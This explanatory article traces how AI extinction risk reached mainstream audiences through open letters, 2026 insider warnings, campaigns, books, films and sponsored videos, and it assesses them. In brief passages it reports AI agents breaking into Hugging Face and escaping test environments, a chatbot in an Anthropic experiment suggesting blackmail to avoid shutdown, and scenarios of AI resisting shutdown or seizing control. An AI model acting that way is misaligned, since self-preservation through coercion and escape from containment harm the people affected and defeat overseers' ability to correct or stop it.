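# Bringing AI extinction risk into mainstream discussion: media campaigns, long interviews, dismissal and the evidence on public opinion

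## The risk claim and how it reached a mass audience

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's prospects. "Extinction risk" refers only to the first. Until about 2023, few people discussed the subject outside a small circle of researchers, philosophers and donors, who wrote mostly for one another on specialist forums. Since then, eminent scientists, company heads and professional campaigners have brought it to newspapers, podcasts, films and online video. In 2026, some of the most widely reported warnings came from current and recently departed employees of the companies that build the most advanced systems.

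### What the claim is

The basic risk claim is that an existential catastrophe from AI is likely enough to deserve serious public attention. Developers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. They train the system on vast amounts of data until it performs well, and they often cannot explain why it does what it does. Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, wrote in 2023 that no one yet knew how to train very powerful systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. If AI systems built this way keep improving until some outdo people at planning, scientific research, persuasion and computer work, and one of them pursues something its makers did not intend, people might be unable to correct it or shut it down. This is because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and controls more resources (specialists call this instrumental convergence).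 A state or a criminal group might also use such a system to make weapons it could not otherwise make.

"Likely enough" can cover a wide range of probabilities. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from AI at one in ten over the next century. In a 2022 survey of AI experts, the median estimate was a 10 percent chance that people would fail to control advanced systems and that extinction, or a similarly permanent disempowerment, would follow. These figures are judgements. There is no record of past cases from which to compute them, and a critic may fairly ask what they rest on. But someone who accepts them can hold the basic risk claim in full while thinking there is a 90 percent chance that this particular disaster will not happen.

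Several stronger claims often accompany the basic risk claim. One is that extinction is nearly certain, as in the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Another is that it will happen within ten years, or within two. A third is that companies should stop training more powerful systems. People can hold one of these views without the others. Someone may want a halt because she is unsure what will happen, while someone else thinks disaster is almost inevitable and a halt unenforceable. Much of the argument over publicity is about which of these claims to present to a general audience. A reader who finds a two-year deadline absurd may well reject the basic risk claim too, even though an objection to the deadline is not an objection to that claim.

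### From hearing of a risk to acting on it

Publicity about a risk can have five effects, and it may achieve one without achieving the next. The first is awareness, which means that people have heard of the risk. The second is belief that the risk is real. The third is concern, which means that people say the risk worries them when asked. The fourth is salience, which means that people rank the risk high among all the things they care about, without being prompted. The fifth is mobilisation, which means that people sign a petition, write to their representative or change their vote. These effects do not always occur in this order. People sometimes sign a petition to please a friend, and they can worry about outcomes they consider improbable, such as a plane crash.

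Awareness, concern, salience and mobilisation each need a different measure. Viewing figures for a video bear on awareness and tell us almost nothing about the other three. Asking people how worried they are that AI will destroy humanity measures concern, but the question itself brings the subject to mind. To measure salience, pollsters have to leave AI out of the question and see whether people mention it. Mobilisation can be counted directly, and so far the counts are low. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a self-published essay about the gap between what people tell pollsters and what they do, gives the example of a march through King's Cross in London on 28 February 2026. The march drew about three hundred people, and PauseAI, one of the two groups behind it, described it as the largest protest ever held specifically on AI safety.

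Prominent people's responses also fall into three groups: rebuttal, dismissal and silence. A rebuttal addresses the argument for the claim, for instance by denying that developers would lose control of such systems. A dismissal sets the claim aside without addressing that argument, and silence means giving no public response.

### Warnings without an audience

Famous people issued warnings long before most of the public paid attention. Stephen Hawking told the BBC in 2014 that AI could end mankind. In January 2015 he, Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts signed a mild open letter on research priorities. The signatories expected great benefits from AI and asked for work on how to avoid creating something unsafe or uncontrollable. Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI later that year, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".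 In early 2023 Musk told an audience in Dubai that AI was one of the biggest risks to the future of civilisation. Bill Gates was less alarmed, saying in March 2023 that machines might one day run out of control but that recent advances had made the problem no more urgent than before.

None of this felt like success to the small community that took the subject seriously. In 2022 a newcomer to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, asked on one of its forums why nobody outside was talking about AI if the risk was so large. The newcomer had quickly searched mainstream news sites and found little on extinction, and more on topics such as how rangers use AI to protect India's tigers. They wrote that a stranger who hears you fear unaligned AI will think you are insane or have watched too many science-fiction films.

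Many of the arguments in the later debate already appeared in the replies. One person observed that everybody remembers smaller versions of other great dangers, such as Ebola and COVID for pandemics and Hiroshima and Nagasaki for nuclear war, but that AI had no such case. Another, trying to think like an editor, pointed out that climate campaigners could ask for lower carbon emissions, whereas nobody had an equivalent request for AI, and that people may as well forget a problem with no remedy. Several disputed the premise. In their experience, most people agreed once somebody explained the problem properly, but then did nothing because they could see nothing to do.

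One participant brought a Swiss survey that fits the dissenters' account better than the newcomer's. Pollsters asked 1,245 members of the public whether they feared an artificial superintelligence and robots taking power over humans. Eleven percent feared it very much and 37 percent a little. Among 327 opinion leaders from business, public administration, science and education, the figures were 2 and 23 percent. The wording, with its mention of robots, encourages dramatic answers, and this is a single survey from one country. Still, it suggests that the newcomer had conflated concern with salience. Concern was already fairly common among people who were asked about the risk, but AI lacked salience, and perhaps a hearing among those with some influence over what gets discussed.

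### The letters of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Their reasons included propaganda, the automation of jobs, human obsolescence and a loss of control over civilisation.

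The letter made the news because of who signed it. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, led by Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and including Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most respected academics in the field, also signed. *FLI Open Letters* later listed a total of 31,810 signatories. That figure is some evidence of mobilisation, but the early lists were unreliable. Two days after the launch, the Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted that pranksters had added false names and that not all the genuine signatories agreed with the letter.

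The letter was easy to attack from either side because it combined a worry with a demand for a six-month pause, which no laboratory carried out. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that six months was far too short and that the halt should be indefinite. The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and others called the letter sensationalist and said its science-fiction scenario drew attention away from harms people were already suffering. Gates declined to sign, saying that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem.

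The letter did change how the subject felt to people who had been nervous about raising it. In the spring of 2023, a contributor to another specialist forum listed recent pieces on AI catastrophe in the *New York Times*, *Time*, CNBC and elsewhere, and told colleagues that they were overestimating how odd they would sound. People discussed this in terms of the Overton window, the range of opinions a person can voice in public without seeming extreme.

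Geoffrey Hinton did as much as anyone to widen the audience for the claim. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work on the neural networks that underlie today's AI systems, and newspapers often call him the godfather of AI. In a television interview in March 2023, he said he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years but now thought it might take 20 or less. Asked about the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he said it was "not inconceivable" and declined to go further. At the start of May he left Google so that he could speak about the dangers without considering the effect on the company. Though mildly worded, his warning carried weight because of his reputation and because, after he left Google, it was hard to dismiss as company marketing.

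On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released the shortest of these documents. Its signatories declared in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...", such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed the signatories by rank. They included Hinton, Bengio and a third Turing laureate, Martin Hellman; the researchers who wrote the standard textbook on AI; professors from Chinese universities; a former president of Estonia; and Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center noted that leaders from Meta had not signed.

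The sentence contains no probability, date or instruction, so it is close to the basic risk claim, though it goes a little further by ranking AI beside nuclear war. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked technical nuance, but he could sign this statement, as the organisers intended. A short preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement is meant to help them do so. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. The announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the subject "further into the overton window". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, gave the Australian broadcaster ABC a plainer reason, that the public "deserves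 to know what the stakes are" (Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*).

The executives' signatures raised a suspicion that persists. Some newspapers asked whether the heads of AI companies were advertising the power of their products, or inviting regulation that would burden smaller rivals more than their own companies. Hinton and Bengio had no such products to sell, but the headlines focused on the executives.

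In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute returned to making demands with another open letter, calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at practically everything. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety described the coalition behind the letter as bipartisan and reported more than 50,000 signatories.

### 2026: warnings from inside

In July 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. About a week later, OpenAI concluded that the agents were probably ones it had been testing for hacking ability. People who feared a loss of control could now point to a real, small-scale example of the danger, which the 2022 forum discussion had found missing. AI researchers soon disagreed about how closely the incident resembled the large-scale danger.

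The warnings reached their widest audience in the second week of September. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and gave his reasons on X. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied the next day that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than ten percent within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. SmarterArticles reproduces both posts, and Tom's Hardware included both the estimate and the accusation in the headline of *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

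Hubinger's figure is somewhat higher than Ord's one in ten, and it covers ten years instead of a hundred. The bigger change was that an employee in good standing, whose job was to address the problem, was telling the public under his own name that his company might be building something lethal. He also went on working there, which shows that people can believe in the risk without demanding a stop.

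Others followed within days. On 10 September Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Coxon told the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg that his worst case was two years, or as little as six months in one scenario with swarms of autonomous agents. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing for deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities. Musk and Hassabis endorsed it. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Amodei also warned that month that within six to twelve months AI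 might be capable of leading a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet.

Politicians had to take a position on the risk. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, before Coxon resigned, and they unveiled it on 23 September. When a reporter asked President Trump on 11 September whether extinction concerned him, he said that it did not and that he worried about failing to win at AI. Soon afterwards he was calling the fear a hoax, which was a dismissal in the strict sense because he gave no reason to think the argument was wrong.

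The range of outlets covering the subject shows how ordinary it had become. The French news agency AFP published an explainer on how AI might wipe out humanity, which Geo News ran in Pakistan as *Doomsday tech* (2026). Tom's Guide, a consumer site best known for reviews of phones and laptops, ran its own explainer, *How AI 'Could kill us all'*. Vox called it the week the AI freakout went mainstream. In a poll taken just afterwards, most American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. These examples are not a systematic count of coverage, and a dramatic resignation will fill the news for a week whatever its subject, so a better test is whether outlets kept covering the risk afterwards.

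Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*, reported on 19 September that more than a hundred AI experts had signed a letter calling for independent oversight of the leading companies. On 13 October, Hinton, Bengio and about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards. They wanted developers to keep advanced models with hacking ability cut off from outside networks at first, and they cited cases in which models had escaped poorly sealed test environments and compromised other people's systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported his argument that the incidents were mainly engineering failures and provide little evidence about existential risk. His argument is reasonable for these incidents,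 since engineers know how to fix a badly sealed test environment. He and the signatories disagree about whether engineers could still fix it with a much more capable system inside.

On 26 October, the claim appeared in a securities filing by Anthropic. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first describe the risks to investors, and Anthropic warned that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The risk section took up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in the rocket company SpaceX's filing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) called these the wildest risk factors in the history of initial public offerings, and a business magazine ran the headline *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

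Companies going public commonly list many risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, so the filing shouldn't be read as a confession. Their lawyers have good reason to list everything, because an investor who loses money can sue over a risk that the company failed to mention. The blogger thezvi read the document closely and, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, made the opposite complaint from the headline writers'. He thought Anthropic had mentioned existential risk only briefly and had played it down to sound like a normal company. Both readings fit the text. Anthropic, which expected a valuation above a trillion dollars, had judged it prudent to tell investors that its technology might threaten humanity, and newspapers covered this as a story about a share sale.

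By December the stronger claims were on the BBC too. According to Fakti.bg's *AI Could Destroy Humanity*, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an investor in Anthropic, told the broadcaster that extinction could come within the next few years. He asked for a moratorium on training the most advanced models, though people could keep using existing ones. Bengio supported him and estimated that there might be about six months left to halt the riskiest work. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, denied that AI would inevitably decide its own future and argued that people could keep control of it with the right rules.

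## The case for telling the whole public plainly

Until recently, most spending on warnings about AI was aimed at people with influence. Over about ten years, wealthy technology donors put hundreds of millions of dollars into nonprofits and grants that urged elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Several groups now think that audience was too small. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, want people who fear superintelligent AI to tell everyone so and to mention extinction explicitly. ControlAI, a British campaign group, pays popular video makers to warn their viewers about the risk. The Existential Risk Observatory, a small Dutch nonprofit, has placed articles about extinction in newspapers since 2021.

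### Why everyone, and why plainly

The political half of the argument is that a lasting halt to training more powerful models would have to come from governments, probably several at once, because a company that stops on its own hands the lead to its rivals. A halt would also cost investors a great deal of money. Politicians seldom do such things unless voters want them to, and voters can't want a halt to something they have never heard of. ControlAI followed this reasoning when it built an online tool that lets people email their representatives about AI risk in seconds. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, told the Inquirer that there was a "massive awareness gap with the public". The Observatory believes press coverage can quickly lead to political attention. In its first year, leading Dutch newspapers printed four of its six opinion pieces, and it obtained a meeting with the chair of the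 parliamentary committee on digitisation. That was quick progress for a tiny organisation, though still far from securing a treaty.

Many people may also already be worried but keep it to themselves. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares describes urging his fellow guests at a dinner with an elected official to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that future AIs might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He feared that AI systems would improve themselves into a superintelligence that wiped out humanity, and he thought this could begin within three years. Soares also reports that members of Congress praised his and Yudkowsky's book in private, but that none of them would endorse it in public.

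Game theorists call something common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else knows it. People who fear extinction but think they are alone will stay quiet, and their silence keeps others quiet too. If this is happening, a blunt public statement is useful even to listeners who already agree, because it shows them that others share their fear. The Swiss survey of the public and opinion leaders is consistent with this, since nearly half the public admitted to some fear. Soares's dinner is weaker evidence, because he can't name the official and concedes that some of his colleagues think politicians at such dinners say what they suppose their supporters want to hear.

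Some campaigners who fear extinction talk instead about job losses, terrorists using chatbots or the water that data centres use, because these sound more reasonable and because message testing has ranked extinction last among people's worries about AI. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page he wrote with Yudkowsky to accompany their book, thinks these campaigners could get the laws they ask for without stopping the danger they fear. Parliament could pass a good law against deepfakes, and companies would go on building superintelligence as before because nothing in the law would stop them. He is happy to point out where the remedies overlap a little, but he thinks a government is extremely unlikely to stumble on an adequate answer to a problem nobody has described to it.

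He adds that someone who argues for a thing she considers secondary will argue for it slightly oddly, and that listeners will notice and conclude she is confused or hiding something. He also doubts there is time to start the public on familiar problems and lead it gradually to the unfamiliar one.

The point about remedies is the strongest of these because it doesn't depend on how audiences react. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is the main danger should accept it. The claim that audiences can tell when a message has been softened is factual, and Soares supports it with his experience in Washington. It also doesn't apply to a campaigner who sincerely cares most about children or jobs, since she isn't hiding anything when she talks about them.

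The defeat of SB 1047, a California AI bill, has been read as evidence both for and against speaking plainly about extinction. In Soares's summary, the bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He advised its drafters, some of them his friends, to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for stronger rules, but they did not. The legislature weakened the bill further and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a milder one might have become law. Soares concluded the opposite. Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were objecting to AI regulation as a gift to China or to established companies, and he took this as a sign that politicians had never understood the bill to be about extinction, since someone who thought everyone might die would hardly ask for an annual report. He acknowledged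 that he and the drafter had each read the same events as support for what they already believed, so the veto doesn't show which of them was right.

He thinks the advance praise for the book is better evidence. He and Yudkowsky approached seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one didn't have time. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, also recommended it. The friend who had helped draft SB 1047 admitted that the endorsements were making them rethink what people could say in public, but was still unsure that a blunter bill would have done better at the time.

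Seven is a small number, and Soares acknowledges that few celebrities responded and that most elected officials and most people who work in AI refused. He also didn't send anyone a softer book for comparison. The qualified statement is perhaps the most informative, because the blunt version neither persuaded its author nor put him off. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, wrote that he was sceptical that the current course of AI would lead to extinction, that this might be a failure of imagination on his part, and that the proposals deserved serious consideration.

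Soares uses "courage" to mean saying what you think the real problem is, though people often hear this as a case for making the strongest claim. He doesn't object to politeness, and he counts it as courageous to tell a senator that he needn't agree. One reader of his essay accepted the advice but rejected the book's thesis, arguing that a person can say just as firmly that there is a real threat and that society should do more about it. Evan Hubinger's "more than ten percent" was plain speech by this standard, and so is "everyone dies". If all the worried experts followed Soares's advice, the public would hear a wide range of probabilities, but an organisation with one press office has to choose which one to present.

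Soares objects to the common argument that a danger deserves attention even if its chance is very small, because the consequences would be so large. Most people have heard this about many things and have learned to ignore it. He thinks that people who privately consider the danger substantial do real damage when they fall back on this argument. Another reader, who broadly agreed about confidence, warned against the opposite mistake of treating a contested belief as obvious, which makes listeners wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots and stop telling him their objections.

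### The *Time* article and the book

Yudkowsky took the blunt approach with a mass readership in March 2023, in his *Time* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wrote that, according to his friends, outsiders who first hear of extinction risk say that perhaps we should not build the AI, then. He found this reaction saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years, and thought that people who responded so sensibly deserved to know how bad the situation was and what it would take to fix it.

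He then told them that governments should stop large training runs everywhere and indefinitely, with no exception for militaries. They should shut down the big computing clusters, cap the computing power anyone may use for training, and lower the cap as methods improve. They should also track every specialised chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, they should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

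Coverage focused on the airstrike. Vice ran the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* and complained that Yudkowsky wanted readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the war his own proposals might start. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already took the risk seriously, some defended him, saying that a treaty nobody will enforce is worth little and that governments would try diplomacy and sanctions before bombs. Others were appalled. One wrote that the plan makes sense for someone who is 99 percent sure of doom but is insane for someone who puts the chance below 20 percent.

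This disagreement shows a drawback of complete candour. Yudkowsky's policy follows from his estimate of the probability of extinction, so an honest account of the policy only persuades people who share that estimate, and most readers of *Time* were meeting the subject for the first time. A much larger group might have agreed that the risk was real and that governments should slow AI development, but they read those claims alongside his estimate and his policy.

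Even so, it is not clear that the article repelled people. One forum member sent it to four friends who had nothing to do with AI or effective altruism. One friend couldn't see why an AI would want to kill everybody, but noted that experts took the possibility seriously and concluded that it made sense to slow development drastically. Another found the danger intuitive and wanted safeguards, but thought the article was overwrought and missing steps. Four friends of one person are too few to generalize from, and the forum member said they were not typical *Time* readers, but their reactions show that a reader can dislike the tone and still accept a good part of the message. A reporter also raised the article at a White House press briefing, where few articles about AI alignment had come up before. Forum members compared the scene to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which officials laugh off a comet.

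*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025, was a second attempt with more preparation. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, MIRI was betting that the public was sick of cautious, focus-grouped language and might turn against AI if someone made the case without hedging. The book's first part explains why a superintelligence would be dangerous. The second tells a story of how the disaster might happen, with the caveat that nobody can know the details, and the third discusses what to do.

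MIRI ran the launch as a campaign. Soares had asked sympathisers to order early, because early orders help a book onto the bestseller lists and the lists influence whether the press pays attention. On publication day, MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025) announced discussion questions for reading groups and offered help with running them, possibly including copies of the book. The campaign worked as far as sales go, and members of the forum LessWrong celebrated in *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* when the book reached seventh place in the *New York Times* list for combined print and electronic nonfiction and eighth in hardcover nonfiction. One of them wondered what the ranking signified, given how few Amazon reviews the book had. A ranking that supporters have worked to produce is better evidence of how numerous and energetic they are than of interest among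 other people.

Reviewers disagreed sharply about the book. Stephen Marche, in the *New York Times*, compared it to a Scientology manual. David Shariatmadari, in the *Guardian*, found it very clear and its conclusions very hard to accept, and thought anyone who cared about the future had a duty to read it. The *New Yorker* listed it among the best books of the year so far.

A more awkward criticism came from people who already believed in the risk. *More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, traced most of the book's argument to mailing lists and blogs from 2005 to 2008. A field of safety research has grown up since then, and many of its researchers do not share MIRI's view that extinction is the default outcome. A newcomer who reads only this book will get one school's opinion, stated with great confidence, and may not learn that other worried researchers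 disagree. That is a problem for an argument that rests on telling the public the truth. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly answer that they were telling the public what they believe, and that other researchers can write their own books.

Plain warnings can also reach people who might respond with violence. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", and the Inquirer noted that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book. That post doesn't show that the book caused the attack, and Lehane had an obvious interest in blaming the rhetoric. Still, campaigners who tell millions of people that a handful of companies may be about to kill them can't assume that everyone will respond peacefully.

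### A scenario and a film

Others have tried to make the danger vivid by telling it as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and criticised its safety practices, published *AI 2027* with Alexander and several colleagues in April 2025. The scenario describes, in dated stages, how an American company racing a Chinese rival uses AI to speed up its own AI research and loses control of the AI it has built. Readers choose between two endings, and in one the AI kills almost everyone.

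The scenario spread because other people kept retelling it. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Michaël Trazzi, who makes interviews and short clips about AI risk, recounts that he heard Kokotajlo and Alexander on a podcast, read the text, and watched an animated version by the YouTuber Drew Spartz. He then watched another version by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, which showed the events with pieces on a board game. Each version made the story more concrete for him, but he still felt he was missing much of the research behind it. If a professional with a strong interest in the subject needed that many passes, a casual viewer who sees one video will probably remember the mood but not the argument.

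Vance read *AI 2027* while he was vice president. When an interviewer then asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Some of Soares's friends thought this was a bad sign, but Soares was pleased that Vance was at last discussing the real problem. Both may be right, because a story about a race can persuade a politician that the race matters and make him more anxious to win it. The date in the title is also a problem, since anyone who rejects the argument can dismiss it once 2027 has passed.

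Filmmakers are taking the same approach with a bigger budget. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat from superhuman AI, had 5.8 million views on YouTube when the Inquirer wrote about it. That is a lot for this subject, although watching a trailer takes less commitment than watching a film. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who founded the research nonprofit Palisade Research, appears prominently in the film. He had practised by talking to strangers in bars, airports and taxis. He found that the specialists' vocabulary meant nothing to them, but that when he said "I think we might all die", they wanted to hear more.

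### Paying other people to say it

ControlAI's own figures show why campaigners turned to creators. The videos on its YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video that it paid another creator to make with it drew 1.6 million, about two hundred times as many, and an episode of the popular science show *SciShow* that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. People watch a channel because they like the person on it, and they don't know anyone on a charity's channel. Sponsorship buys ControlAI an audience that someone else spent years gathering, and some of that person's credibility. The Inquirer does not give the prices, so the figures show that sponsorship reaches more people, but not that it is cheap.

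A fellowship supports creators rather than single videos. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and taught them about AI. They included former climate activists and a woman who had made videos about books. In return, 60 percent of what they published in those weeks had to be about AI's effects on society. The quota covered automation at work as well as catastrophe, so a fellow could meet it without mentioning extinction. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, talks mainly about AI and jobs. She was born in Kenya and spent most of her adult life in London. About 70 percent of her audience are women, and many belong to the African diaspora. She said that being in San Francisco had made her realise who was missing from the discussion.

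The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, gives grants through its Digital Media Accelerator. It has funded 30 projects through the programme since 2025 and plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to the application form. Opponents call this purchased opinion.

Soares's argument for plain speech depends on speakers meaning what they say, and sponsored warnings may not meet that condition. Hank Green, the YouTube star behind *SciShow*, took ControlAI's sponsorship, but when asked for his own view he said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". He takes opposing views seriously and has interviewed people who hold them, including one of the book's authors, without payment. None of this is dishonest, but if listeners can tell when a speaker lacks conviction, a sponsored warning should persuade them less than the same words from a believer, and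 view counts don't measure that difference.

Spartz, whose channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, used one of his own videos to teach the Berkeley fellows about framing. The video covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down, and at first hardly anyone watched it. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and by his account the video went on to get ten million views.

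The video's title misleads people who don't check it against the paper, and most won't. It presents a detail as the main finding and omits that this was an experiment with a chatbot in which nobody was murdered. Spartz didn't invent the word, and a viewer who checks will find something in the paper that corresponds to it. Some of the ten million people who clicked watched long enough to hear the context, but the much larger number who scrolled past saw only the title.

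Campaigners who defend plain speech say that softened messages mislead people about the stakes and that audiences eventually notice. An inflated headline like this one is open to the same complaint, because it misleads by exaggerating. It also gives critics an easy rebuttal, since they can refute the title without addressing the experiment, which was alarming enough when described correctly. Spartz could reply that an accurate title informs nobody if nobody clicks on it, and his first attempt supports this. He has since moved towards stories about how superhuman AI might take over, which are at least presented as stories and which he says evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

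### What a dollar of attention buys

Donors who want to pay for such videos need some way to choose between them. In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen published a first attempt, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, named after an organisation that compares charities by how much good they do per dollar. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute. A viewer-minute is one minute of video watched by one person, and the adjusted number for a channel is

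views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

which they then divide by the channel's cost. Cost includes the market value of the makers' unpaid time, and they subtract any income from advertising and sponsors.

The three weights are judgements. Qa is the value of the audience, with the average person set at 1. Most audiences should fall between 0.1 and 100, though Abramovitch suggests the value might go as high as a billion for an audience of only the president of the United States. Qf, the fidelity of the message, is how well a video conveys something important compared with an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. If you would swap four minutes of a video for one minute of Miles, its Qf is a quarter. Qm is how closely the message matches what the donor wants people to hear, on a scale from −1 to 1. A donor who wants viewers to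 change careers might give 0.5 to a video that calls for a pause and −1 to one that calls for faster AI development.

To score Miles's own channel, Abramovitch found about $300,000 in grants to Miles over three years and extrapolated that to $1 million over ten. Abramovitch used a computer program to collect the views and lengths of the videos, and assumed that the average viewer watched a third of each. That gave 31.6 million viewer-minutes, or about 31.6 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch set the audience weight at 12. Fidelity is 1 by definition, and if the match of message is also 1, the score rises to about 380.

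For comparison, a 30-second advertisement during the 2025 Super Bowl cost about $8 million and reached 120 million people. That is 60 million viewer-minutes, or 7.5 per dollar, which Abramovitch and Chen round to 8. They apply an audience weight of 3 because the viewers are mostly American, which gives 24 weighted minutes per dollar. Paying people the average world wage of about $6 an hour to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar before weighting, slightly more than the advertisement's 7.5.

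Before weighting, Miles beats the Super Bowl by about four to one. Weighting raises that to about sixteen to one, because Abramovitch gives Miles's audience a weight of 12 and the Super Bowl's a weight of 3. He chose 12 partly because he had asked around 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers and they all thought of Miles first. Most of them were people he met at social gatherings in San Francisco, and he grants that this skews the result towards people involved in AI safety. Their answers show that Miles has influenced people in that world, but not that his average viewer resembles them. Elsewhere in the discussion, Abramovitch suggests income as a rough guide to the weight, which would put the average American at 7. Using 7 instead of 3 would give the Super Bowl a score of about 52.

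This number is an odd choice to support a campaign aimed at everybody, because the audience weight favours viewers who might become researchers or who have money and power. Someone who wants to reach voters because politicians follow them should weight all voters in a country about equally.

The basic data are shaky as well. Miles replied that his funding had been only about $300,000 and that the estimate had left out his videos for Computerphile, a much larger channel that accounts for most of his viewing time. He calculated that Abramovitch and Chen had underrated him by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. His correction goes slightly too far, since the $1 million figure was meant to include the value of his time and somebody also had to pay for Computerphile. But an estimate that can change by a factor of ten when its best-known subject checks it isn't reliable enough to guide much funding.

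The dispute with Trazzi was sharper. Abramovitch and Chen had given his TikTok clips 18 per dollar, and Trazzi calculated 389. Their cost figure was three times his. They used $24,000, which included earlier unpaid weeks, while he counted only the four weeks covered by his grant, at $2,000 a week. Most of the remaining difference came from viewing time. Abramovitch had asked for minutes but received views, so he multiplied the views by the average clip length. The result was far too low, probably because Trazzi's most popular clips are much longer than his average one.

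Trazzi then accepted an even higher cost of $26,000, supplied a total of 4.15 million viewer-minutes, and got 160 per dollar before weighting. Both men handled these corrections sensibly, but they differed widely on the weights. Abramovitch had set the overall quality of the clips at 0.1. Trazzi put it at 2, then halved that after another forum member said he struggled to imagine high fidelity for anything on TikTok. The clips score 16 per dollar with Abramovitch's weight, which is below the Super Bowl, and 160 with Trazzi's revised weight, which is several times above it. Abramovitch remarked that creators in general wanted whatever method gave them better numbers. That is no doubt true, and it is why a formula with three adjustable judgements needs an independent check.

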